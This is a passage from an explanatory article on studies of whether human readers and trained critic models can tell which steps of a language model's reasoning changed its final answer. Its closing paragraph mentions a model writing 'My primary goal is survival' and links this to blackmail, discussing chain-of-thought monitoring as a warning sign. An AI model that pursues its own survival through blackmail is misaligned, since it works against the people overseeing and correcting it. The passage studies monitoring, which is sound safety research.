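One question shows why the task was so hard. In the problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice of earlier sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began a different sentence, "So first, maybe I should find". A reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence that restates the numbers, but deleting that one did not count as changing the later sentence, presumably because the model could still read the numbers in the problem.

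The experiment therefore tested whether people could predict what the model would write next, which is not quite the same as testing whether they understood its reasoning. Levy and colleagues had the model always choose the most probable token, so a slight change in probabilities could make it write a different sentence. The models also solved all of these problems, so the results don't show whether people can find the steps that matter for the answer.

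### Asking models to find the consequential steps

Du and colleagues tested whether language models could pick out the steps that matter for the answer, to see how well a reader could detect differences like the one between the two self-checks described earlier.

The researchers used two kinds of reader, both based on four Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters. Judges were given instructions but no extra training. They saw the problem, the correct answer, the whole response and one step, and estimated that step's advantage on a scale from −1 to 1. Critics were the same models, trained on rollout results from 80% of the data. Both kinds of reader could see how the response ended when they rated a step.

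Only about 2% of the steps were consequential, so a reader could be right about 98% of the time by calling every step unimportant. Du and colleagues therefore used the area under the precision–recall curve rather than accuracy. The reader ranks the steps from most to least important. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of steps so far that are consequential, and recall is the share of all consequential steps found so far.

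Suppose 2 of 100 steps are consequential and a reader ranks them 1st and 4th. Precision is 1/1 at rank 1 and 2/4 at rank 4, and the area under the precision-recall curve is roughly the average of these, 0.75. If the reader ranks them 10th and 50th, the area is (0.10 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.07. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.02.

Even a perfect reader would not score 1, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts and some are wrong. Du and colleagues estimated a realistic maximum, called the noise ceiling, by ranking the steps using half of the rollouts and scoring this ranking against labels from the other half. The estimate was about 0.6.

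The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065, more than three times the score of a random ranking but about a ninth of the ceiling. On a separate set of competition problems, AMC 23, its score was a sixth of the ceiling. Larger judges did better than smaller ones, but only when Du and colleagues asked them for the advantage directly. When the researchers instead asked for the probability of the final answer after each step and subtracted neighbouring estimates, judges of every size did no better than chance.

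Training helped a lot, but mainly on responses that ended in a wrong answer. The ranges in the table cover critics of different sizes.

| Measure | Wrong answers: critics | Wrong answers: ceiling | Right answers: critics | Right answers: ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, both test sets | 0.18–0.32 | about 0.6 | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Precision in the top 0.5% of steps, held-out data | 0.55–0.60 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.08–0.16 | 0.72 |
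| Precision in the top 0.5% of steps, AMC 23 | 0.55–0.72 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.18–0.29 | 0.56 |

On wrong answers, the critics reached roughly half the ceiling, and their few most confident choices roughly matched it. One critic exceeded the ceiling, which is possible because the ceiling comes from a noisy ranking based on half the rollouts. On right answers, the critics reached only 10 to 20% of the ceiling.

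### Why right answers are harder

Du and colleagues offer several explanations for this gap. Responses with wrong answers often have a consequential step that states the final answer, and a critic can learn to spot such steps without learning much else. Obvious mistakes may also be easier to recognise than the insight that solves a problem. Or the text of a correct solution may contain little information about which steps were consequential, which would explain why larger critics did hardly any better than smaller ones.

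Another result from Du and colleagues supports the first explanation. They also trained and tested critics on advantage towards the correct answer, instead of the answer the response gave. The two answers are the same when a response is correct, so the change only affects incorrect responses, where the critic has to find the steps that changed the probability of getting the problem right. Relative to chance, the critics were no better at this than at finding the consequential steps in correct responses.

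The critics did not keep their lead on wrong answers, which suggests that mistakes are not generally easy to recognise. The critics seem to have been good mainly at finding where a particular wrong answer came from, and a sentence that states the answer often shows this.

Any reader may also struggle to judge a step's advantage from its text, because the advantage depends on how likely the model was to write that step anyway, which the text doesn't show. Training a critic on the model's own rollouts gives the critic some information about this likelihood, which may be why training helped.

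A low score on this test is therefore not evidence that the text is false. A reader may understand what a calculation does without knowing whether the model was likely to get it wrong.

The main results come from responses by a 1.7-billion-parameter model with thinking mode off. Du and colleagues found the same gap with an 8-billion-parameter model. They tried thinking mode only on the smallest model, where the critics scored 0.037 to 0.066 on their training problems, against a ceiling of about 0.3. All the problems were mathematical. Turning points may be easier or harder to see in traces from much larger models, and a more capable judge than the 27-billion-parameter one might find more of them.

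### Using a trace to decide where to look

These results are a problem for anyone who uses a judge to decide which steps deserve credit. Some training methods use a process reward model to score each step and reward it separately. If the scores come from the text alone, they may favour sentences that sound decisive over those that changed the outcome.

Reading the steps can still save effort by suggesting where to run an experiment. In a 200-step response with a wrong answer, the top 0.5% is a single step, and the step a trained critic picks is consequential more than half the time. Testing that step with 392 rollouts on each side, enough to detect an advantage of 0.1, takes 784 rollouts, while sampling 50 at every step takes about 10,000. On correct responses, the critic's first choice is usually wrong, so reading doesn't save this effort.

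If a model writes "My primary goal is survival", someone monitoring it for harmful intent has a reason to look more closely at what it is about to do, even if writing the sentence doesn't affect what it does. The small measured effect suggests that training a model not to write such sentences would do little to prevent blackmail, and the monitor would lose a warning sign.
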